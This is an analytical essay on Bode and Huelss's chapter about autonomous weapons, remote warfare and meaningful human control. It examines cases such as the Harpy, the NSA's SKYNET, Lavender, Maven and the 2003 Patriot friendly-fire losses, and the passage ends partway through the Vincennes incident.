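# Bode and Huelss, "The Future of Remote Warfare?": Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control

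## The chapter, its authors and the meaning of remote warfare

"The Future of Remote Warfare? Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control" is a 2021 book chapter by Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, two scholars of international relations. It is about weapons that can find and attack targets without a person directing them, and how their use by armed forces affects human control. Bode and Huelss look mainly at weapons that armies already own, rather than the future machines that the phrase "killer robots" suggests. They argue that people's control over many of these existing weapons is already weak, and that armed forces have come to treat this as normal.

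Bode was an associate professor and Huelss an assistant professor at the Centre for War Studies of the University of Southern Denmark. Bode led AUTONORMS, a project funded by the European Research Council that studies how AI in weapons may change international norms on the use of force, and Huelss was a researcher on it.

The chapter is the thirteenth of fourteen in *Remote Warfare* (McKay, Watson and Karlshøj-Pedersen, 2021), an edited volume of papers from a conference at the University of Kent in April 2019. The university's School of Politics and International Relations ran the conference with the Oxford Research Group (ORG), a London think-tank on security. All three editors came from ORG: Alasdair McKay was its senior editor, Megan Karlshøj-Pedersen a research and policy officer, and Abigail Watson its former research manager. One of their themes is the secrecy of remote warfare, which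 lets governments fight largely out of public view. Bode and Huelss have a similar worry about weapons, where they see rules on force changing without debate. The publisher, a volunteer-run website called E-International Relations, also put the chapter online for free on 16 February 2021, under the shorter title *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*.

### Remote warfare, narrow and wide

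Bode and Huelss use ORG's definition of remote warfare, in which a state counters threats from far away without sending large forces of its own. Drones are its most visible form. Bode and Huelss mention others, such as hiring private military companies or relying on air power and local allies, but their argument is about weapons.

The volume uses the term more broadly. In the opening chapter, Watson and McKay list the measures that states usually combine: training and arming local forces, sending special forces, hiring contractors, carrying out air strikes with crewed or uncrewed aircraft, and sharing intelligence. Their main example is Libya in 2011, where NATO aircraft bombed, small teams of French, British and Qatari special forces trained the rebels, and Libyans did most of the fighting on the ground. "Remote" in this sense means that the intervening army stays back from the front line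 while others fight at close quarters.

Later in 2021, Biegon, Rauta and Watts (2021) argued in *Remote warfare*, their introduction to a special issue of the journal *Defence Studies*, that the term is a buzzword. Rubrick Biegon and Tom Watts had also written a chapter of the ORG volume. They give four marks of a buzzword: it follows a current fashion, it is vague, different groups stretch it to suit their own purposes, and it carries a judgement about policy. They think remote warfare has all four. They do not want scholars to drop the subject, and they grant that a buzzword can start useful research. They object that some writers use the term for technology that lets soldiers kill from far away, while others use it for delegation, where a state gets someone else to do the fighting. In a shorter article that December, Biegon and colleagues asked what property connects an autonomous weapon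 with military aid to a partner's army.

ORG's definition does not settle the question. Both practices counter threats at a distance and spare a state from sending large forces, but so does much warfare that nobody would consider new. Whether the question weakens Bode and Huelss's argument depends on what they think an autonomous weapon removes from the battlefield.

### Autonomous weapons and the control loop

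Bode and Huelss borrow their definition of autonomous weapons systems (AWS) from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which had set it out for UN talks in Geneva. In *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016), an AWS is any weapon with autonomy in its "critical functions", meaning that it can select and attack targets without human intervention. Selecting means to "search for or detect, identify, track, select", and attacking means to "use force against, neutralize, damage or destroy". An aircraft that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is therefore not an AWS if a person picks the target and orders the strike. In a 2022 restatement, the ICRC explained that a person activates an AWS, which then triggers a strike itself when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile.

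The ICRC kept the definition broad on purpose, so that governments could learn from weapons already in service. That suits Bode and Huelss, and other definitions would not. The British one, which SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) quotes, requires a machine "capable of understanding a higher-level of intent and direction". A missile that homes in on radar signals falls far short of that. (SIPRI is the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and its survey is the chapter's main source on existing weapons.)

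Bode and Huelss describe the critical functions of these weapons as "AI-driven", which the ICRC did not. The term is loose, because the target recognition software in SIPRI's survey mostly compared sensor readings with stored patterns, and machine learning for target recognition was still confined to the laboratory. Air defence systems still worked on the same principle as the Mark 56, an automatic system from the Second World War. Bode and Huelss concede near the end of the chapter that few systems in operation have significant AI capacities. So their evidence about human control mostly concerns older and simpler automation. It may well apply more strongly to AI, whose workings are harder for an operator to question, but that is an inference.

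Another set of terms describes the operator's role. A weapon with a person "in the loop" attacks only if that person approves, while a weapon with a person "on the loop" attacks unless that person stops it. When people are "out of the loop", nobody can intervene. Some weapons can switch between these modes, so the labels often describe how a weapon is used better than they describe the weapon itself.

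SIPRI's researchers found 154 systems with some automation in targeting. Fifty used software to advise a person who decided whether to attack, and 49 could attack without an operator's direct involvement. The researchers could not tell which of these applied to another 31. The remaining 24 were surveillance systems, 23 of them unarmed and one of unknown status. Bode and Huelss cite the total as "at least 154 weapons systems in use", which is an overstatement because the count includes the surveillance systems, models still in development and several that no army ever adopted.

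Three cases show how the definitions work together.

The MQ-9 Reaper is a drone whose crew may sit on a different continent from the target. As Biegon and colleagues point out, it has some automated capabilities, but its operators exercise a good deal of judgement and control over the use of force. Its use is remote warfare with a person in the loop, so the Reaper is not an autonomous weapons system (AWS).

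The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area, then dives onto a target and explodes. People choose the area and the kind of target before launch. The Harpy flies there, searches for radar signals, and attacks a radar station it finds. No one approves each strike. The Harpy is an AWS, and because the people who launched it are far away, its use is also remote warfare.

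A Patriot missile battery, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, is harder to classify. SIPRI describes two modes for such air defence systems. In one, the operator must approve every launch. In the other, the system fires by itself within limits people have set, while an operator watches and can abort. The battery fits the ICRC's wording for an AWS only in the second mode. Its crew need not be remote, since the battery may be in the war zone it defends.

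The buzzword criticism has force here. A soldier can be far from the target or from the decision. The Reaper's crew is far from the target but makes the decision, while the Patriot's crew may be in the middle of the war and leave the decision to a computer. Bode and Huelss put both kinds of distance on one scale when they call AWS "an extreme version of remote warfare". That works well enough for the Harpy but badly for air defence, which provides much of their evidence about human control, so their argument cannot depend on the word "remote".

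### The chapter's four examples

Bode and Huelss write that "AI-driven autonomy has already become a new reality of warfare", and they name four systems as examples. They admit that "autonomous weapons" is a problematic catch-all for such different machines, and say they are interested in systems short of full autonomy. Even allowing for this, some of the four support the claim better than others.

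Taranis, a British unmanned combat aircraft, was a demonstrator. The government promised in the UK Ministry of Defence's *New Taranis combat aircraft thunders into view* that military crews on the ground would control such aircraft at all times if they ever entered service. The first flight, on 10 August 2013, lasted 15 minutes, and according to the Ministry of Defence a test pilot from the manufacturer, BAE Systems, was in command. AIN's *Taranis flight test details described* (2016) lists eleven people in the ground station: a mission commander, a pilot, four other crew and safety staff and five technical specialists. A third round of tests ended in August 2015, by which time, AIN reported, government and industry had spent just over £200 million. BAE Systems still calls Taranis a technology demonstrator, so it is evidence of what Britain wanted to be able to build but provides little evidence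 of how anyone fights.

The SGR-A1 was a South Korean gun turret made by Samsung for guarding borders. Its cameras detected people by heat and movement, and it could reportedly recognise raised arms as surrender. SIPRI found that it could only alert an operator, who then took over, spoke to the person through the turret's audio equipment and decided whether to fire. Each turret needed at least two people, an operator and a commander. The ICRC noted in 2016 that sentry weapons in use seemed to remain under remote control for opening fire. Press reports placed the gun in the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas, but SIPRI says it was never there, because the 1953 armistice forbids such weapons in the zone. The South Korean army tried it out in Afghanistan and Iraq, and had retired it by 2017.

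The South Korean company DODAAM built a rival turret, the Super aEgis II, to do everything from detection to firing on its own. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards. DODAAM added a mode in which an operator must enter a password before the gun can fire, and the company says all its customers use that mode.

The Harpy and its successor, the Harop, are the strongest of the four examples. The Harpy works with complete autonomy after launch. The Harop can do the same, or it can send pictures to an operator, who can call off the attack until a few seconds before impact. Israel has exported the Harpy and similar weapons to many countries. SIPRI's researchers thought that forces reserved the autonomous mode for attacks on air defences, and Watts and Bode's later *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* lists both weapons as anti-radiation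 systems, which home in on radar. In 2017 SIPRI knew of only four loitering munitions in service, all Israeli, that could find and attack targets alone. Britain, Germany and the United States had all begun similar projects and cancelled them, partly because of cost and technical problems and partly because of unease about the automation itself. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon that it could not control at all times.

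The remaining example is the Uran-9, a Russian ground vehicle that Bode and Huelss name once, in their list, without describing how its operators control it or what it has done in the field. There is some reason for caution about ground systems in general, because land is a harder environment for a robot than air or sea. SIPRI found that most ground systems could navigate alone only in places mapped beforehand. PAX's *Where to draw the line* (2021) surveys armed air and ground robots with automated critical functions, including some in production and others still in development. The Uran-9's place in the list therefore proves very little by itself.

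So only one of the four examples is clearly a weapon in service that selects and attacks targets without an operator. The same SIPRI survey contains better evidence for a "new reality", since it found that at least 89 countries have automatic air defence systems. These systems are old and unglamorous, and Bode and Huelss discuss them later in the chapter, where their argument is stronger.

### The thesis in four premises

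The argument concerns norms, which Bode and Huelss loosely define as standards of appropriate action. A norm in this sense need not be a law, and nobody need have written it down. Put in order, the steps are these:

1. AWS extend remote warfare. Like drones, they keep soldiers out of danger, and they can also remove the immediate human decision to use lethal force.
2. In weapons that armed forces already use, automation has compromised human control, sometimes even where a person must approve the attack.
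3. Armed forces keep using these weapons and other states do not object, so this weaker form of control comes to seem acceptable.
4. Norms on the use of force therefore change through practice, without a debate in which anyone decides to change them.

The argument depends less on the first premise than its position suggests. Even if no army ever fields a weapon that removes the human decision entirely, the second and third premises would still lead to the fourth, because they concern operators who are present but have too little information or time to do more than accept the machine's output. For the same reason, the weakness of the four examples harms the argument only to a limited extent.

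The second premise is a factual claim about operators, and accident investigations can support or undermine it. The third is harder to establish, since other states may stay silent because they accept a practice or because they know too little about it to object. Armed forces also haven't always accepted what engineers offered them. Examples include the buyers of the Super aEgis II, a gun for use against people, and the US Air Force, in a case involving munitions that roam in search of targets. Automation that shoots down incoming missiles has spread much more widely. If practice does create norms, it may be creating a permissive one for air defence and a stricter one for weapons that search for targets.

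## Three kinds of distance: physical, emotional and cognitive

Bode and Huelss begin with an old inequality in war, where one side can kill at little risk to itself. They think AWS deepen it by creating physical distance from danger, emotional distance from the fighting, and cognitive distance from the information an operator would need to question a target. Most of what they write about physical and emotional distance applies equally to drones with human pilots. Automation affects cognitive distance most, and most of the evidence since 2021 also concerns cognitive distance.

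### Physical distance and shared risk

Bode and Huelss grant that armies have always wanted to keep their own soldiers safe, and even have a duty to. But they worry about what complete safety does to the moral basis of killing in war. They take this concern from the American legal scholar Paul Kahn, who wrote *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002) after NATO's air campaign over Kosovo.

Kaempf, in *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War*, sets out the same reasoning in more detail. Killing a person is normally murder, so soldiers need special permission to kill. They have it because soldiers on opposing sides threaten each other, and each may kill in self-defence. The permission doesn't depend on the enemy's personal guilt, since the soldiers on the other side have usually done them no wrong, or on the justice of the cause, since soldiers don't answer for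 their government's decision to fight. Neither side may kill civilians, because civilians threaten nobody. Once one side runs no risk, it can no longer claim self-defence and loses its permission to kill. Kahn concluded that riskless war must become something like policing, where force needs a justification specific to the person it is used against.

Kaempf admits that wars have hardly ever been symmetrical; every army looks for an advantage. This is an obvious difficulty for his argument, so he measures risk across a whole war. His clearest case is Kosovo in 1999, the first American war without a US combat death. But he then needs a threshold somewhere between an ordinary ambush and Kosovo, and it is hard to see where to put it.

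Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, discusses a well-known example from the First World War, in which the poet Robert Graves had an enemy soldier in his sights but decided not to shoot when he saw that the man was bathing. Many people admire Graves for this, but the bather was a legitimate target under the law. If mutual risk had to exist in each encounter, the law would be wrong to allow the shot. Kaempf's version is consistent with the example, because the bather's army was still a danger to Graves's.

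The philosopher Bradley Strawser, whom Bode and Huelss cite only in passing, reaches the opposite conclusion from Kahn. Olsthoorn quotes his "principle of unnecessary risk", under which a commander who orders someone to achieve a good goal must not expose that person to potentially lethal danger unless the danger helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. The means must also be just and must not make the world worse. Strawser infers a duty to use drones on justified missions. He calls drones "an extension of a long historical trajectory" of moving fighters further from their enemies, a line quoted in 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014).

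Strawser has the stronger argument about enemy soldiers. But his principle assumes that the mission is already justified, and safe weapons may tempt governments into missions that are not. Olsthoorn observes that a drone may kill fewer civilians than a crewed aircraft on the same mission, but that governments also send drones to places like Pakistan and Yemen, where crewed aircraft were not an option. Drone strikes in those places should be compared with no attack at all.

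Keeping soldiers safe can also endanger civilians. About 500 civilians died in the Kosovo war, and the military ethicist Martin Cook remarked that NATO's bombing would have been more precise from lower, riskier altitudes. Drones reduce that trade-off because they can fly low and slow without endangering a crew. In *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) judge autonomous weapons by whether they redistribute risk fairly, and argue that some would.

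None of this separates an AWS from an ordinary drone. A Reaper pilot on another continent is already about as safe as a soldier can be, and letting a computer take the shot would not make the pilot safer. Autonomy adds safety where remote control fails, or where a job, such as the Harpy's search for radar stations, would otherwise bring people within range. This does extend riskless war, but fairly narrowly, and on Kahn's view the moral damage came earlier, with high-altitude bombing.

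### Emotional distance

Bode and Huelss also think that AWS cut their users off from the brutality of war. They acknowledge the main counterexample, that drone crews watch their targets closely on live video, which can create intimacy. But they reply that watching still differs from living through combat.

The concession may be larger than Bode and Huelss acknowledge. In the 1970s the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who treated Vietnam veterans, described "numbed" warfare, in which a distant attacker's victims do not exist for him psychologically. Olsthoorn contrasts this with the work of Peter Lee, a former Royal Air Force chaplain who studied British Reaper teams. Lee found that the crew of a Tornado jet flying low over an enemy may be more detached than a Reaper crew. Drone pilots can suffer post-traumatic stress and moral injury. Olsthoorn suggests that distance may even be beneficial,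 because pilots far from the battle have less cause for frustration or revenge.

If the attachment comes from watching, autonomy can remove it. The people who launch a Harpy don't have to see the radar crew it kills. AWS do differ from drones in this respect, and Bode and Huelss could have discussed the difference more, though we would need evidence from the crews of such weapons to know whether it makes them more willing to attack.

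Bode and Huelss take their evidence about the people on the ground from drone strikes. They cite *Living Under Drones*, a 2012 study of US strikes in Pakistan by law clinics at Stanford and New York University, on the sense of injustice and helplessness that remote strikes leave. They also quote Kahn's view that American military superiority creates the conditions for more terrorism. Olsthoorn reports a Pakistani Taliban commander's claim that each drone attack brought him three or four suicide bombers, mostly from the victims' families, though the commander had his own reasons to say so. Bode and Huelss write of populations affected by "the increasingly autonomous use of force", but the drones over Pakistan had human pilots.

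Bode and Huelss explain that governments want such weapons because they are averse to casualties. Kaempf traces American casualty aversion to the Vietnam War, after which the US armed forces reorganised to lose fewer people. When the Taliban regime collapsed in 2001, the United States had only 214 CIA operatives and special forces soldiers on the ground. Yet by August 2012 it had lost 1,961 service members in Afghanistan and 4,422 in Iraq. Kaempf considers these losses low for two such long wars, but they are also evidence that a supposedly casualty-averse country can fight on for years. Bode and Huelss mention Russia's air campaign in Syria as a sign that casualty aversion isn't confined to democracies. Russia's enormous losses in Ukraine since 2022 make that example look much weaker.

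### Cognitive distance and the missing grounds for doubt

The argument about cognitive distance starts from the point that an operator needs more than a right of veto to disagree with a computer. The operator also needs another source of information, such as a direct view of the target or a report that the software did not use. But armies use software to recognise targets because it can process more data than people can, so often nobody has independent information to check the result against. An operator may know that the software is wrong one time in ten but be unable to tell whether it is wrong in a particular case.

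Bode and Huelss take the phrase "doubt algorithms" from the political geographer Louise Amoore. Her *Doubtful Algorithms* describes how much uncertainty goes into a machine-learning system before anyone uses it. One designer of border control software told her that he "plays with" his neural networks. He took an experimental model to the border officers in the next building, compared its scores with the results they wanted, and adjusted it. A small change in the weights could alter a decision. Designers also choose how sensitive a model should be, partly according to how many alarms the staff can handle. These choices are all open to argument, but the person using the system receives only a number between 0 and 1. Amoore therefore calls the human in the loop "an impossible figure", who cannot engage with the doubts behind the number.

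Amoore disagrees with Bode and Huelss about the cause, however. They blame "black box" machines whose reasoning nobody can retrace. Amoore explicitly separates her argument from that complaint and adds that human judgement is opaque too. Software that explains each recommendation would help if opacity is to blame, but it would help much less if Amoore is right, because designers settled the contestable questions when they chose the data and the threshold.

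The chapter's example is SKYNET, a programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) made public the agency's slides from June 2012, which describe an attempt to find al-Qaeda couriers from phone records. The NSA had records for about 55 million phones in Pakistan, and it linked seven phones to known couriers. Analysts trained a program on the travel and calling patterns of six of the seven phones and tested whether it could find the seventh among other people's phones, then repeated this for each courier. When the program was set to miss half the couriers, its false alarm rate was 0.18%. With extra training data, the rate fell to 0.008%.

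At a rate of 0.18%, the program would flag about 99,000 innocent people out of 55 million, as Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) points out. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of the phones belonged to couriers. The program would find 500 of them, so about one flagged phone in 200 would be a courier's. At the lower rate, it would flag 4,400 innocent people, and about one flagged phone in ten would be a courier's. The analysts looked at the highest scores instead of everyone above a threshold, which should improve the odds. The NSA was already monitoring 21 of the top 500 phones, and the slides present this as a sign of success.

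Among the phones that had been to both Peshawar and Lahore, the highest-scoring one probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Zaidan often reported from conflict areas, according to Nextgov. The NSA's slide lists his employer and also describes him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he has "absolutely" denied, according to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*. So the analysts had other information about him, but it did not lead them to doubt the score, because their own files supported it.

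SKYNET is weaker evidence about weapons because the slides describe an experiment in finding people to watch, and none of them connects a score with a strike. Communications data did help to select people for killing, however. According to Geographical Imaginations' *digital capture and physical kill* (2015), many of the people whom US drone crews tracked and killed came to notice through such data. Bode and Huelss quote Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA: "We kill people based on metadata."

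### Software that suggests targets

Much closer evidence came from Gaza. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets in the war that began in October 2023. They said a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers did not have to check its reasons or the raw intelligence. One source spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was male. At that pace, one person could review the whole list in about 206 hours. The officers said the army knew the program was wrong in roughly 10% of cases, or about 3,700 people if that rate held for the whole list. Another system, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a marked man had gone home, and aircraft then bombed the house, usually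 at night with his family inside.

The Israeli army rejected this account in a statement to *The Guardian* in April 2024. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, denied using AI to identify militants, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders can't settle the dispute from anonymous testimony and an official denial, and the figure of 20 seconds comes from a single source. But in both accounts, a person approves the targets. The accounts differ on what that person did, which is the question Bode and Huelss wanted people to ask.

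Speed is easier to document. The army counted 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an essay that accuses Israel of genocide, argues that only AI could have supplied so many. He also writes that two days into the war, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked at a cabinet meeting why the air force had hit only 1,500 targets. Told that the army did not have 5,000 approved ones, Netanyahu replied, "I don't care about targets." This story slightly weakens the claim in the essay's title, since a government with that attitude might have bombed heavily even without AI. AI could add a file and an approval for each strike. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, discusses a legal analysis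 that found Lavender in breach of international humanitarian law.

The United States fought at a similar pace in Iran in 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. That is about 430 a day, almost the same as in Gaza. The Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps commanders choose targets, supported the strikes. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems mostly worked as programmed, but that the people operating them may have been unable to keep up. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, Harper (2026) reports that by September a Pentagon official put the number of Maven users above 100,000.

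After a deadly strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab, a Ukrainian drone developer spoke of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, in Livingstone (2026), *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. But old maps or a careless analyst can also put a school on a target list, so we can conclude little about AI from the strike without a record of how the school got there. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, revised in 2023, addresses such worries by calling for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but sets no minimum time for that judgement. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* sensibly recommends that analysts learn when to question the machine, though they also need the means to do so.

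Neither Lavender nor Maven is an autonomous weapons system, because people approve the attacks. The two systems are much better evidence for Bode and Huelss's claim about human control than for their claim about autonomous weapons.

### Precision and "solutionism"

The United States argued at UN talks in 2018 that autonomy could make the laws of war easier to obey by making attacks more precise. Bode and Huelss call this "purely speculative", especially for cities. The law requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants, and Bode and Huelss follow the roboticist Noel Sharkey in arguing that this distinction is hard to program. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a guard or a farmer, and a soldier has to infer which from the situation.

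The American claim is stronger for precision than for judgement, though. A guided bomb can land exactly where it was aimed and still hit the wrong house. Sharkey's objection also depends partly on what machines could do in 2010, so better machines could weaken it. Bode and Huelss's second objection does not depend on the state of the technology. They borrow the word "solutionism" from the writer Evgeny Morozov, for the belief that every problem has a technical answer. They say that whether people should leave decisions about killing to a machine is a political question, even if the machine makes those decisions well. That is fair, but it doesn't refute the American argument, which requires only that the machines kill fewer civilians than human soldiers would.

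*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of AI in Somalia. Civilian harm rose after the military introduced AI, and Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The rise may have other causes, including the looser rules for strikes that Washington adopted for Somalia in 2017, but the burden of proof lies with those who promised fewer deaths. Ben Daniel writes that unintended deaths increased as Israeli bombs became more accurate, because precision became a reason to bomb more.

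### Ukraine and air defence crews

The war in Ukraine does not fit the claim about asymmetry well. Both armies fly huge numbers of small attack drones, many costing a few hundred dollars. The pilots steer by live video from a few miles behind the front, and each army hunts the other's pilots. Because jamming often cuts the radio link, engineers on both sides have added software that keeps a drone on its target after the pilot has chosen it. Autonomy is therefore growing in a war where both armies are in great danger, and cheap drones have helped the smaller army hold out. *AI-enabled remote warfare*, an article in the journal *International Politics*, had already raised the possibility that AI would favour mass over precision, which would be a break from the usual Western approach to remote warfare.

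Asymmetry could return where only one side can afford the software, or where the other has no drones at all. Some developing states support a ban because they fear this. But autonomy does not produce the asymmetry by itself, since it depends on who is fighting whom. Cognitive distance is also not very great as long as the pilot chooses the target on video and the software only follows it. It would grow if the drone also searched for targets.

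Air defence crews, who may be in the middle of the war themselves, are an even harder case. An enemy has good reason to destroy their battery first, so Kahn's condition of mutual risk is fully met, and they are not emotionally remote from a missile coming towards them. Yet they may know the target only as a symbol on a screen, labelled by a computer, and have only seconds to object. Being close to danger makes this worse, because their own lives may depend on firing quickly.

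Cognitive distance can therefore exist without physical or emotional distance. It also isn't really an asymmetry between enemies, since two equally matched armies could both rely on screens that their operators have no way to question.

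## Meaningful human control and the record of air defence systems

Bode and Huelss think air defence crews have often fallen short of a standard called meaningful human control, even when a person made the final decision to fire. Their main example is a Patriot battery that destroyed a British jet in 2003. The official findings on that loss support their claim that the crew knew little, but not their claim that nobody questioned the weapon afterwards.

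### The standard and its rivals

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on UK policy. Its vagueness was partly deliberate. According to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), the group wanted to make room for negotiation, and the phrase helped diplomats get past a deadlock over how to define autonomy.

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes developed the idea in a 2016 briefing paper for the UN talks. They began with two premises. It is unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control, and a person who presses a "fire" button on a computer's advice, without understanding the situation, does not really control it either. They then listed factors that would strengthen control:

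- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user
- timely human action, and the capacity to intervene in time
- human accountability for the result

Bode and Huelss point out that Roff and Moyes do not explain how these factors fit together or how much of each is enough. They also ask whether a person must authorise every attack or whether it is enough to watch and be able to stop one, and whether engineers can build control into a weapon in advance. Finally, they ask whether someone who carries out a computer's recommendation, with no access to the reasons for it, has meaningful control. They leave the first two questions open but clearly think the answer to the last is no. They concede that even a fighter pilot's control may not be meaningful, which makes it harder to say what automation has taken away.

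The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Bode and Watts list this as another label in the same debate, but it sets a different standard. American officials have argued that people can exercise judgement over the use of force without manually controlling the weapon, by deciding beforehand where, when and why to use it. "Meaningful human command", a less common phrase, also focuses on the commander who sets the mission and its limits rather than on the operator. An officer who switches a battery to automatic mode during a missile attack could meet both standards, but would meet the standard of meaningful human control only if it allows one decision to cover many attacks, which is one of the questions Bode and Huelss leave open.

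### Two friendly aircraft

The Patriot has two modes, and only the semi-automatic one requires an operator to approve each launch. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist who had worked with the system for over 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to intercept missiles at the edge of space, where there were few other objects to mistake for them. The Patriot operates in lower and much busier airspace, and its automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence a decision.

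When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle each step, so crews used it against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley thinks the Army was too pleased with the results after the war. It then reduced the training and experience of its crews.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew saw a symbol showing such a missile coming straight at them. The battery signalled the aircraft to identify itself but got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

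The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, describes failures in both the aircraft and the Patriot battery. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not show. The Patriot's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, when they should have covered only those that Iraq might have. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Army had trained the crew to fire early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

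The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation as a contributing factor, meaning that the battery was working without a proper link to its headquarters. FlightGlobal (2004) called this an "autonomous mode", but the term does not describe how the battery was set to fire. Neither the British summary nor American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), which reports the US findings, names the firing mode. Both state that the crew fired, and according to the British summary they had a minute to decide whether to do so. Bode and Watts quote an account in which a 22-year-old second lieutenant, fresh out of training, "made the call". These accounts fit semi-automatic mode, at least for this type of target. Hawley implies that batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles at the time, but the computer had not classified the Tornado as one.

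Bode and Huelss are probably right that the crew were in the loop but lacked the information to doubt the computer. Bode and Watts, however, class an operator who approves a target selected by a program as only "on the loop", so the same lieutenant could count as either in or on the loop.

The second loss, which Bode and Huelss do not describe, arguably supports their argument better than the first. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could check a target before a launcher fired. On 2 April, radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but a launcher brought to ready in automatic mode would fire immediately, and one did. The interceptor searched for the missile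 with its own seeker, found a US Navy F-18 instead and killed the pilot.

Hawley says the officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot in the heat of the moment. The Army's board recommended a reprimand because he could still have aborted the missile in flight, but Hawley considers that judgment hindsight. Commanders had added a human check after the first accident, and the person responsible for that check triggered the second accident.

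### Counting the errors, and the response to them

Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among the Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Machine Failing*, counts three incidents in 12, or 25%. Ding includes an incident on 25 March in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, hurting nobody. This appears to account for both the extra incident and the extra engagement. Hawley's figure is better for mistaken launches because the Patriot had not fired at the F-16. Neither figure is an error rate for identifying aircraft, which would also have to include all the friendly aircraft that Patriots tracked but did not fire on.

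Bode and Huelss are wrong to write that nobody has questioned the use of the Patriot in relation to these deaths. Their own chapter cites a Pentagon advisory panel that thought the Patriot had too much autonomy. The British inquiry made 12 recommendations, and Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the Patriot's broad criteria and weak rules of engagement had contributed to the loss. The US Army held its own inquiry, and one of its generals asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

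The US Air Force went furthest, taking away the Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again during the campaign, and similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications.

The evidence supports a narrower version of the claim. Hawley found that training was not much longer than before, that the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient, and that the same kinds of incident kept happening in tests of new software. The Pentagon panel was "puzzled" that years of poor performance by the Patriot's identification system in exercises had never led to a robust fix. Bode and Watts word the complaint more carefully than the chapter does, accepting that the accidents changed some tactics but saying that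 they did not make states reconsider how much automation is appropriate. This leaves open whether that failure to reconsider amounts to a norm.

The Patriot also gives some reason to worry about MHC as a legal standard. US policy already required "positive human control" over such systems. According to Hawley, nobody clearly defined this requirement, and officials considered it met by little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". Bode and Watts trace the requirement to a 1987 law, although the wording Hawley quotes covers strategic defences against missiles early in their flight, which the Patriot does not provide. If a treaty demanded meaningful control without defining it, states could easily claim to comply with just as little.

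### The Vincennes, Petrov and other cases

The chapter mentions three other incidents, each in a sentence or two. The deadliest happened on 3 July 1988, when the US cruiser *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system, which links its radar, computers and missiles, correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might. Four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar, the captain decided to fire.

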